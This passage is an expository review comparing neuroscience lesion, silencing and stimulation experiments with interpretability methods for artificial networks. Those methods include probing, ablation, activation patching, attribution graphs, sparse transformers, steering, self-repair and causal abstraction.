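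Copies of the same information may also be in different places. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on a motor area at the front of the mouse brain, where activity during a delay predicts the coming movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity departed from its usual pattern but quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, so silencing only one side would have made the area look less important than it is.

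The brain can also adapt while the experiment is running. To account for this, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys and tracked their choices from the first trial. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

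In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. In sessions with a clear effect, they initially got about 60 per cent of trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone after 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. At the end of the session, the two monkeys that the team checked still tended to ignore a treat on the affected side. The monkeys had apparently found another way to do the trained task, but not other tasks.

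Averaging over a long session could easily hide an effect of this kind. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough LIP cells active to take over almost immediately, and also point to differences in the stimulus. This seems plausible, but Jeurissen's study doesn't quite refute Katz's. Silencing LIP mainly made the monkeys favour one target, and its effect on their sensitivity was inconsistent. In the motion task, the dots were on the unaffected side. The results are good evidence that LIP influences which target a monkey picks, but weaker evidence that it adds up the motion.

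Compensation can be even faster. In 2018 Fetsch and colleagues used light to suppress groups of similarly tuned cells in MT, which biased the monkeys' choices away from the direction those cells preferred. This bias weakened over tens of minutes, and it largely disappeared when the dots and the suppression lasted longer than about a third of a second. So an experiment with long stimuli might have found no effect even in MT, where the evidence for a causal role is strongest.

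Permanent damage gives the brain more time to adapt. Newsome and colleagues describe monkeys with small lesions in MT, 2 to 3 square millimetres in size. The day after the injection that caused the lesion, the monkeys' motion thresholds were three to eight times higher than before on the affected side but unchanged on the other side. With daily practice, thresholds returned to normal within a week. A monkey with a complete lesion of MT in one hemisphere had a permanent deficit, though a smaller one than in the first week. An experimenter who first tested the monkeys with small lesions on the eighth day would have concluded that the task did not require MT.

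### When silencing an area changes behaviour

A clear effect does not prove that the brain uses the information in that activity either. Newsome and colleagues raised this problem about their own lesion experiments, noting that MT might only supply a steady, unspecific drive to another area that carries the signals for judging direction. Removing that drive would impair the judgement even if the brain did not use the direction signals in MT.

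In 2015, Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced a region that helps to control song in zebra finches, and the birds' singing broke down at once. But after permanent lesions of the same region, the song recovered on its own. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing disrupted circuits further along. Otchy and colleagues found that it disturbed a later song area, called HVC, and that HVC's activity returned to normal within days of a lesion, at about the same pace as the song. The singing did not depend on detailed signals from the silenced region, but HVC could not work properly when its usual input suddenly stopped.

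Behavioural recovery after a lesion therefore doesn't show whether the brain normally uses the damaged region. The small MT lesions and the songbird lesions both caused temporary deficits, but MT normally contributes to the judgement, while the song region turned out to be dispensable. Otchy and colleagues could tell because they also recorded from the later area. For MT, the evidence comes from stimulation. Current at two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart pushed a monkey's choices in opposite directions, which an unspecific drive could not explain.

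Such side effects on other areas also occur in the circuits for decisions. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, is connected to LIP in both directions. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the colliculus biased monkeys' choices, slowed their decisions, and slightly reduced the rate at which activity built up in LIP. Some of the change in behaviour might therefore have come through LIP, even though the drug did not act there directly.

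Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance what operation they think a brain area performs, and work out which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. By this standard, a bias in a particular direction is a much better test than a loss of performance, because almost any account of an area predicts a loss of performance.

### Choosing the cells

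Electrical current excites whatever lies near the electrode, and drugs silence whole patches of tissue. Newer methods can target individual cells. Researchers make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein that triggers spikes, then shape a laser beam to hit chosen cells. A fluorescent calcium signal lets them watch those cells and their neighbours at the same time.

Three experiments in mice show how few cells can affect behaviour. Marshel and colleagues (2019) trained mice to tell vertical from horizontal gratings, then activated cells in visual cortex that preferred one of the two orientations. The mice responded as if they had seen the matching grating, sometimes after the researchers stimulated only around 20 cells. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) found an effect from activating two cells. They chose cells that tended to activate a larger group related to the task. Activating these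 cells improved the animals' performance, while activating unrelated cells made it worse. Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) trained mice to report stimulation of the part of cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The mice needed about 14 active cells to detect the stimulation, and activating more than about 37 did not improve their performance.

These numbers don't mean that the brain normally bases a decision on 14 cells, or on two. In the first two experiments, the stimulated cells activated many others with similar properties, so the readout may have responded to the whole group. In the third, the mice had learned to detect an artificial signal, as the monkeys had learned to detect currents, and the mice's sensitivity changed with practice. The methods add control over **Δ**. An experimenter who knows which cells fired and how they are tuned can compare groups of the same size to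 test whether the effect depends on the cells' tuning or only on their number.

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues proposed in 2017 to use this control to test a particular readout. The experimenter imposes patterns of activity on the neurons, chosen so that different readouts would interpret them differently, and checks which interpretation the animal's choices follow. Applied to the toy example with two neurons, the test would compare two hypotheses. Either the brain computes the decoder's difference, r₁ − r₂, and answers "B" above 2, or it computes the sum, r₁ + r₂, and answers "B" above 22. Four patterns that occurred naturally in the training trials are enough:

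| Imposed counts (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Answer if the brain uses the difference | Answer if it uses the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | A | A |
| (12, 13) | A | B |
| (10, 7) | B | A |
| (16, 13) | B | B |

The animal's answers to the second and third patterns show whether it uses the information the decoder found. If it answers A to the second and B to the third, it is using the same information as the decoder. If it gives the reverse answers, the decoder found information that the brain doesn't use. If it answers both at random, it probably isn't using these two neurons in either way. It matters that the patterns are natural, because a readout might treat an unusual pattern differently.

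The second part of the design varies the stimulus separately. Normally a line tilted left produces A-like activity in these neurons and in every other area that receives the same information. The experimenter can instead show the left-tilted line while imposing a B-like pattern on the two neurons. If the animal answers "B", this shows that it followed the neurons, while "A" shows that the information reached the decision by another route. If its answers fall in between, the experimenter can measure each influence by comparing all four combinations of stimulus and pattern. This design is the causal counterpart of intersection information.

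The experimenter has to overwrite the natural activity, not just add to it, in enough cells to affect the animal's answer. If thousands of other neurons still carry the A-like signal, the animal may answer "A" even though its readout gives the two controlled neurons their full share of weight. The test is therefore most informative when the answer changes.

Combining silencing with recording avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter does not need the animal's behaviour to change. Hou and colleagues (2026) did this within single areas, MT and V4. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose a similar experiment across two areas, recording choice correlations in MSTd while VIP is silenced. According to their models, the correlations should roughly double if the brain had been giving VIP too much weight and stay about the same if it had been nearly ignoring VIP, though the monkey's accuracy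 would be the same in both cases.

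## What can be tested in an artificial network whose weights are all known?

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

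Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. Each layer takes its input from these lists and adds its output to them, so a later layer can use what any earlier layer added. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's.

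Researchers with a copy of the network have most of what the experimenters in earlier sections lacked:

- Every unit: no unrecorded cell can be driving the recorded ones.
- No measurement noise: each activation is a stored number, not a blurred trace of spikes or an average over a million neurons.
- Exact repeats: the same input gives the same activations every time. There are no choice correlations, because nothing fluctuates while the input is fixed.
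- The readout weights: the researcher can look them up instead of inferring them from behaviour.
- Any intervention: the researcher can set any activation to any value, in every unit at once if necessary, and know exactly what changed.

### Two readers of the same activity

A tiny network illustrates these advantages. It receives two numbers, x and z, and a layer of two units computes **h** = (x + z, x − z). The next layer has one unit with weights (1, 1), so its input is (x + z) + (x − z) = 2x. A probe, a decoder trained on a network's internal activity, can recover z perfectly by taking half the difference between the two activations in **h**. But z has no effect on the next layer. If x is 3, changing z from 1 to 2 changes **h** from (4, 2) to (5, 1), and the next unit's input is 6 both times.

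Anyone who knows the weights can work this out without running the network. Raising z by 1 changes the activity by **Δ** = (1, −1), and **w**ᵀ**Δ** = 1 − 1 = 0. The same product determined the effect of electrical stimulation on a monkey's choices, but here both **w** and **Δ** are known.

If the next layer also has a second unit, with weights of (1, 0), that unit's input is x + z, which rises from 4 to 5 when z changes. The activity in **h**, the probe and the first unit are all the same as before, but z now affects the input to the next layer. To show that a network makes no use of z, a researcher therefore has to check every unit that receives input from **h**. In a transformer, these can include units in all the later layers, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Finding a unit whose input depends on z doesn't show that the network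 uses z either. If the network's output gives the second unit a weight of zero, z still has no effect on behaviour.

The training data can also fail to distinguish x from z. If they happen to be equal on every training example, then **h** is (2x, 0), and a probe with weights of (½, ½) recovers z perfectly. These weights point in the same direction as the first unit's, so the unit seems to read z when it actually reads x. To tell which one it reads, the researcher has to change z while holding x fixed.

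### What early probes could and could not show

Probing became popular with language model researchers in the late 2010s, and they soon faced the same problem as neuroscientists. They often took a probe's high accuracy at predicting a word's part of speech, for example, as a sign that the network relied on grammar.

Some of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself, which may memorise an answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat", for example, might always count as a verb. They trained probes on the activity of ELMo, a language model, to predict either the real tags or the random ones, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

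| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were equally good at the real task, but the largest was almost as good at a meaningless task. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

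Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a model's internal states will work when a researcher inserts them into the model. Early states in a chain of reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

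A control task tests the probe, but not whether the network uses what the probe decodes. The probe for z in the tiny network would pass any such test, since it needs only two weights and no memorisation.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a property can be decoded from a network that had no reason to learn it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, and a second set on the same number of ordinary pairs. Tense could not help the first set, because it never varied. They then tested how well probes could tell present from past tense in new sentences. In one type of network, the probes were 82.8 per cent accurate after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent accurate after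 ordinary training, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Results were similar when probes distinguished singular from plural subjects and objects.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which were already trained on other text. When the networks started from random representations instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

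Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, although this was irrelevant to the task. Larger networks kept more of this information.

These experiments show that being able to decode a property from a network isn't evidence that the training task required it, but they don't quite show that the trained networks ignore the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might respond oddly to one in the present tense, and the probes could not detect this.

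### Removing what a probe finds

The next step is to delete the property and see whether the network performs worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activity onto the directions that did not affect that probe's output, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's last step then predicted each word from the altered activity. Before any removal, it was right about 94 per cent of the time, because in this test BERT could see the word it had to predict.

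| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

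The column for random directions shows that removing 738 of them harms the model nearly as severely as removing the grammatical relations, so most of the damage is weak evidence about grammar. The evidence for part of speech is much clearer. When the researchers gave the model back the part-of-speech labels and retrained its final step, accuracy returned to 97.3 per cent.

A probe could accurately recover where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage that removal caused (0.085), though six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

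This test covers only the final step, which predicts the word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. The result also depends on whether the word is hidden from BERT. When they hid it, as in BERT's training, removing the directions that encode the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. Silencing a brain area removes everything that its cells carry. Removing selected directions comes closer to deleting a single variable, but it can also remove others that are correlated with it.

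### Replacing activity

Deleting a property from a network's activity can leave activity unlike any the network normally produces. Activation patching is a gentler test. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Panzeri and colleagues' similar design for brains leaves thousands of neurons uncontrolled, whereas a researcher can overwrite every unit in an artificial network.

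The result still depends on what the researcher copies. In the tiny network, suppose the first input has x = 3 and z = 1, so that **h** is (4, 2), and the second has x = 5 and z = 2, so that **h** is (7, 3). Copying all of **h** from the second run into the first raises the first unit's input from 6 to 10. This increase comes entirely from x, though it could look like an effect of z. The difference between the two activations depends only on z. Copying just that difference and keeping the original sum gives (5, 1), and the first unit's input stays at 6. Hu and colleagues make a related point about real models, where patching results can vary with how researchers construct the second input and how they measure the effect.

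With patching, the researcher knows what the intervention did to the network's units, whereas electrical stimulation of a brain may also excite fibres passing through from elsewhere. But the researcher still cannot tell from a change in the output which of the many routes through the network produced it.

### Tracing the routes

Even when all of a transformer's weights are known, there's usually no single number for how strongly a unit in layer 2 affects one in layer 9, because the network's layers contain nonlinear steps. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, gets around this with a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace some of the network's nonlinear parts. Transcoders are wider layers trained to give the same output from the same input while keeping most of their units inactive. These units, called features, tend to be easier to interpret than the original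 neurons.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The researchers add back whatever error the transcoders make on the input in question, so the replacement gives the same output as the original on that input. They also fix the attention heads and the normalisation, a step that rescales activity, at the values from that run. Everything left between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then, in the form that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives,

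A = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the source's activation and w_st is the total weight from source to target. The effects of all sources add up to the target's input. A diagram of them is an attribution graph.

In the tiny network, z contributes (1, −1) to **h** for each unit of its size, and x contributes (1, 1). Multiplying these by the readers' weights gives w_st. For x = 3 and z = 2:

| | First reader, weights (1, 1) | Second reader, weights (1, 0) |
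|---|---|---|
| Effect of x | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Effect of z | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Total input | 6 | 5 |

The attribution graph would contain an arrow from z to the second reader and none to the first. Neuroscientists had to use fluctuations shared by V1 and V2 to infer which V1 activity V2 follows, but a third source could also produce those fluctuations. An attribution graph starts from the connections themselves, so common input can't create a false arrow between two features.

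However, the arrows describe the replacement. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, notes that a graph can be internally consistent and still wrongly predict how the original model behaves. The study therefore switched off features in the original and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Holding the attention heads fixed also leaves out how the network selects which tokens to attend to, which is sometimes the most interesting part.

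Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid the replacement and trace effects between the model's own neurons. On a standard test of whether a verb agrees with its subject, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Avoiding the replacement removes one source of error, but the method still relies on gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, warn that gradients can understate a connection. If an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token, a small change in its input has almost no effect, while a large one could switch it to another token.

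### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues analyse a network's weights instead of its activity. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices of the form **uv**ᵀ. Each of these computes a weighted sum of the incoming activity **h**, given by **v**ᵀ**h**, and outputs **u** multiplied by that sum. If **h** is at right angles to **v**, the sum is zero and the matrix contributes nothing.

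In the tiny network, one piece reads (1, 1) and feeds the first unit, and the other reads (1, 0) and feeds the second. Changing z affects only the second piece. Which pieces matter also depends on the input. If z = −x, then **h** is (0, 2x), and deleting the second piece changes nothing for that input.

The researchers applied this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They ended up with about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. A piece counts as unneeded only if it can be removed in any combination with other unneeded pieces. This strict condition guards against two pieces that cancel each other and look dispensable only because the experimenter removed both.

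The decomposition met the condition only partly. When unneeded pieces were removed at random, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27 per cent of its original training. The team also used a program to search for the most damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had diverged from the original's by 0.83 (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), and after 320 steps by 40.2. Some pieces that the method classes as unneeded can therefore still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness would be desirable, since a search can exploit faint interference that almost never matters, but they would like more robustness than they have. The method also requires a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the pieces that process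 a chosen set of data.

Another approach is to train a network whose weights are easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a circuit that does this with 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the closing mark belongs. Across their set of tasks, the network still performed well when the researchers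 fixed every node outside that task's circuit at its average value, and badly when they fixed only the circuit's nodes this way.

The quotation-mark circuit relies mainly on four components, which together have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 are a practical form of the second-reader problem, because any of them could matter in some other task. A person could check all 32, but a similar check would be infeasible in an ordinary transformer, where nearly every weight is nonzero.

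The weights also led to a prediction about mistakes. Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

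According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. This kind of analysis removes the largest unknown in the brain experiments, the readout weights. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ones.

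To learn about ordinary models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two models' activity at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change into the ordinary model's activity. The ordinary model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. The procedure worked less well on a second task.

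### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A researcher can also ask whether a direction that detects a concept well is also good for changing behaviour. The toy example with two neurons and two tilted lines shows why it may not be. The average responses differed by (4, 0), but the best decoder's weights were (1, −1). If a later cell adds the two responses, pushing the activity along (1, 0) changes that cell's input, but pushing it along (1, −1) does not.

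Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these two directions and many in between, using the formula

**w** ∝ (Σ + λ**I**)⁻¹**Δμ**

**Δμ** is the difference between the average activity with and without a concept, Σ is the covariance within each group, and **I** is the identity matrix. Increasing λ moves the result from close to the best decoder toward the plain difference between averages. In the toy example, λ = 0 gives (1, −1), λ = 9 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0).

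They tested three language models on two concepts, whether a statement is true and whether a review is positive. They used every direction both as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the model's activity to shift its behaviour. Since a strong enough push will change almost anything, they compared the directions after setting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

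The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference between averages. Steering worked best in directions closer to the difference between averages. The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, however, it steered about as well as the difference between averages.

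Shafran and Geva (2026) offer an explanation in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They calculated how a small change in activity at one point in a network changes the output through all the later layers at once. Because this calculation includes every reader, it deals with the second-reader problem for small changes. In four language models, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions of activity, about 1 per cent of those available. Linear probes were only partly aligned with these directions. Moving the activity along a probe's direction affected the output 38 per cent more than moving it in a random direction, and moving it along the difference between averages increased the effect by a further 26 per cent.

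They then trained probes that could use only the 128 most influential directions. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17 per cent in one model to 118 per cent in another, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. So most of the information an ordinary probe finds is also present in the activity that affects the output, but ordinary training does not favour that activity.

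The influential directions also change with the text. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting the same concept in different passages. These directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and, in most of the models, remained very different in later ones. For the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", they calculated the effect of a "green" direction on the chance that the model would answer "green". The effect was 3.2 times as large when they applied the direction at the word "green" as at the final word, where the model gives its answer.

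## What stays undecided when every weight is known?

Researchers with a copy of a network can run it to settle many questions that neuroscientists still argue about, such as whether a given change in activity alters the output for a given input. The teams that silenced LIP got different results, perhaps partly because they silenced different amounts of tissue. But two teams that disagree about an attention head can switch off exactly the same head on exactly the same text and get the same answer.

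But each run covers only one input. One example can show that a network sometimes uses a variable, but showing that it never does requires covering every input, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. In the tiny network with two readers, the weights alone were enough to prove that z had no effect on one of them. In an ordinary language model, a claim like that is usually based on a sample of texts. More computing power would allow larger samples, but some questions would stay open even if we could run the network on every possible text.

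### Parts with substitutes

Suppose that unit a has the value 1, unit b computes max(0, 1 − 2a), and the network's output is a + b. Normally b is 0 and the output is 1. If a researcher removes a, then b rises to 1 and the output is still 1. Removing b alone also leaves the output at 1, but removing both gives 0. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that the output depends on neither.

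Something similar happens in language models, where researchers call it self-repair. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and defined

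self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and its replacement adds almost nothing, the score should fall by about 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in the later layers. It was usually partial and very uneven. When they removed a head, the network might compensate for almost none of its effect on one token and more than all of it on another, where the prediction improved.

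Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the size falls by 2 per cent and the correct token's score was 15, the rescaling adds about 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this step explains up to about 30 per cent of self-repair on average. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds x and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

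Removing one part of a model can understate that part's role, because other parts may compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the circuit helps the model to answer "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the name-copying. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

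Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement made one unit at a time on the intact network. They propose measuring each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and looking for heads whose effect grows. This identified the eight known backups better than the best method that used only the intact model, scoring 0.94 against 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 10,296 possible pairs, 487,344 triples and about 10⁴³ sets in all.

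Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that these parts are really waiting for a failure. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons by degrees. A dose λ of 1 left it as it was, 0 removed the difference between true and false, and −1 reversed it. The contribution of a later unit to the verdict followed a straight line:

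E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose that a unit's own contribution is 1 and its γ is −2. It normally contributes −1, which counts against the model's answer, and +1 once the signal is gone. The intermediate doses show that the unit was opposing the signal all along, in proportion to the signal's strength. A researcher who only deleted the signal would wrongly think that a backup had switched on. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of the slopes from the weights, without running the model. They tested one task at one position in the text, so other kinds of repair may work differently.

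Both patterns may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed from a model one by one, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same backup response.

Unlike the monkeys that relearned a task over hundreds of trials, these networks compensate within a single run, and their weights never change. A researcher can therefore trace the whole process. But tracing can't settle whether a fully compensated part counts as important, a question that Rushing and Nanda raise. In the example with a and b, removing a changes the output by 0 if b is free to respond, and by 1 if the researcher holds b at its usual value. Both numbers are correct. The second seems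 closer to what people mean when they say the network uses a, because a produces the output when nothing has been damaged.

The problem is often less serious when the goal is to find circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers usually need to know only whether a part matters, and a few parts matter so much that partial repair doesn't hide their effect. But removing a part, like deleting a property, can put the network in a state that no input would produce.

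### A chip that engineers understand

Even when removing a part clearly changes the output, that doesn't show what the part does. Hu and colleagues make this one of five principles for inferring mechanisms, and it is why they advise starting from a hypothesis about the operation that a part performs.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how much one can learn without such a hypothesis by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

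Removing transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games from starting in 1,560. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that one game needed while starting up and another did not, but a researcher might have mistaken one for a transistor specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Recording did little better. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show is directly related to brightness. A decoder could presumably have estimated brightness from them. Another method tested whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers, influence its accumulator, which collects results, but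 in one game it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some matched the clock and the signal that determines whether the chip reads from or writes to memory. The chip depends on both signals, but finding them revealed little about how it computes.

This result supports a narrower conclusion than "full access doesn't help". Engineers do understand the chip in terms of instructions, registers and adders, but none of these appeared in the data by itself. Jonas and Kording also had only three complicated behaviours to work with, and they suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Gao and colleagues did study a single simple behaviour, and they used the bracket-counting circuit to predict one of their model's mistakes.

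### One network, two algorithms

Any hypothesis about how a network works refers to variables that the researcher chooses. For example, a network might take two inputs, x and z, each 0 or 1, and have a hidden layer that holds a single number, h = x + 2z. The network outputs 1 if h is 1 or 2, which happens when exactly one input is 1. One reading is that the hidden layer stores the two inputs and the network compares them afterwards. Another is that the hidden layer already holds the answer, along with a copy of x.

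| Hidden value h | First reading: (x, z) | Second reading: (answer, x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Both tests start from h = 0. To test the first reading, we change x to 1. The table gives h = 1, and the output becomes 1, as predicted. To test the second, we change the answer to 1 but leave x at 0. The table gives h = 2, and the output is again 1, as predicted. Every such change produces the predicted output under both readings, so these experiments can't show which algorithm the network follows.

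This kind of claim is formally called causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm if some mapping connects its states to the algorithm's variables so that changing either has matching effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, it can connect any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always leave different states in each layer, and that for every required output, each layer has some state that produces it. The mapping can then work like the table above. It identifies the input from the state, looks up the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and assigns any new combination of values to a state that produces the output the algorithm would give.

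Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using the task with two names and language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. They measured how often changing the mapped variable changed the model's answer as the algorithm required. In models with random weights, the score on held-out examples reached 100 per cent, so most of the apparent algorithm must have come from the mapping. A linear mapping came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose at roughly the same time as the model learned the task.

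Probes raised the same problem, and a similar control helps. A researcher can run the analysis on an untrained network and see how much of the result remains. Allowing only linear mappings also helps, but this assumes that networks store variables linearly. In the toy network, no single threshold on h recovers x or the answer, so a linear test would reject both readings, although the network plainly responds to x. Sutter and colleagues note that they prove only that a mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore a safeguard, though the random models passed that test too.

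A researcher who reads the toy network's weights knows exactly what happens next. The output step compares h with two thresholds. The ambiguity appears when the researcher translates this comparison into variables that people find meaningful.

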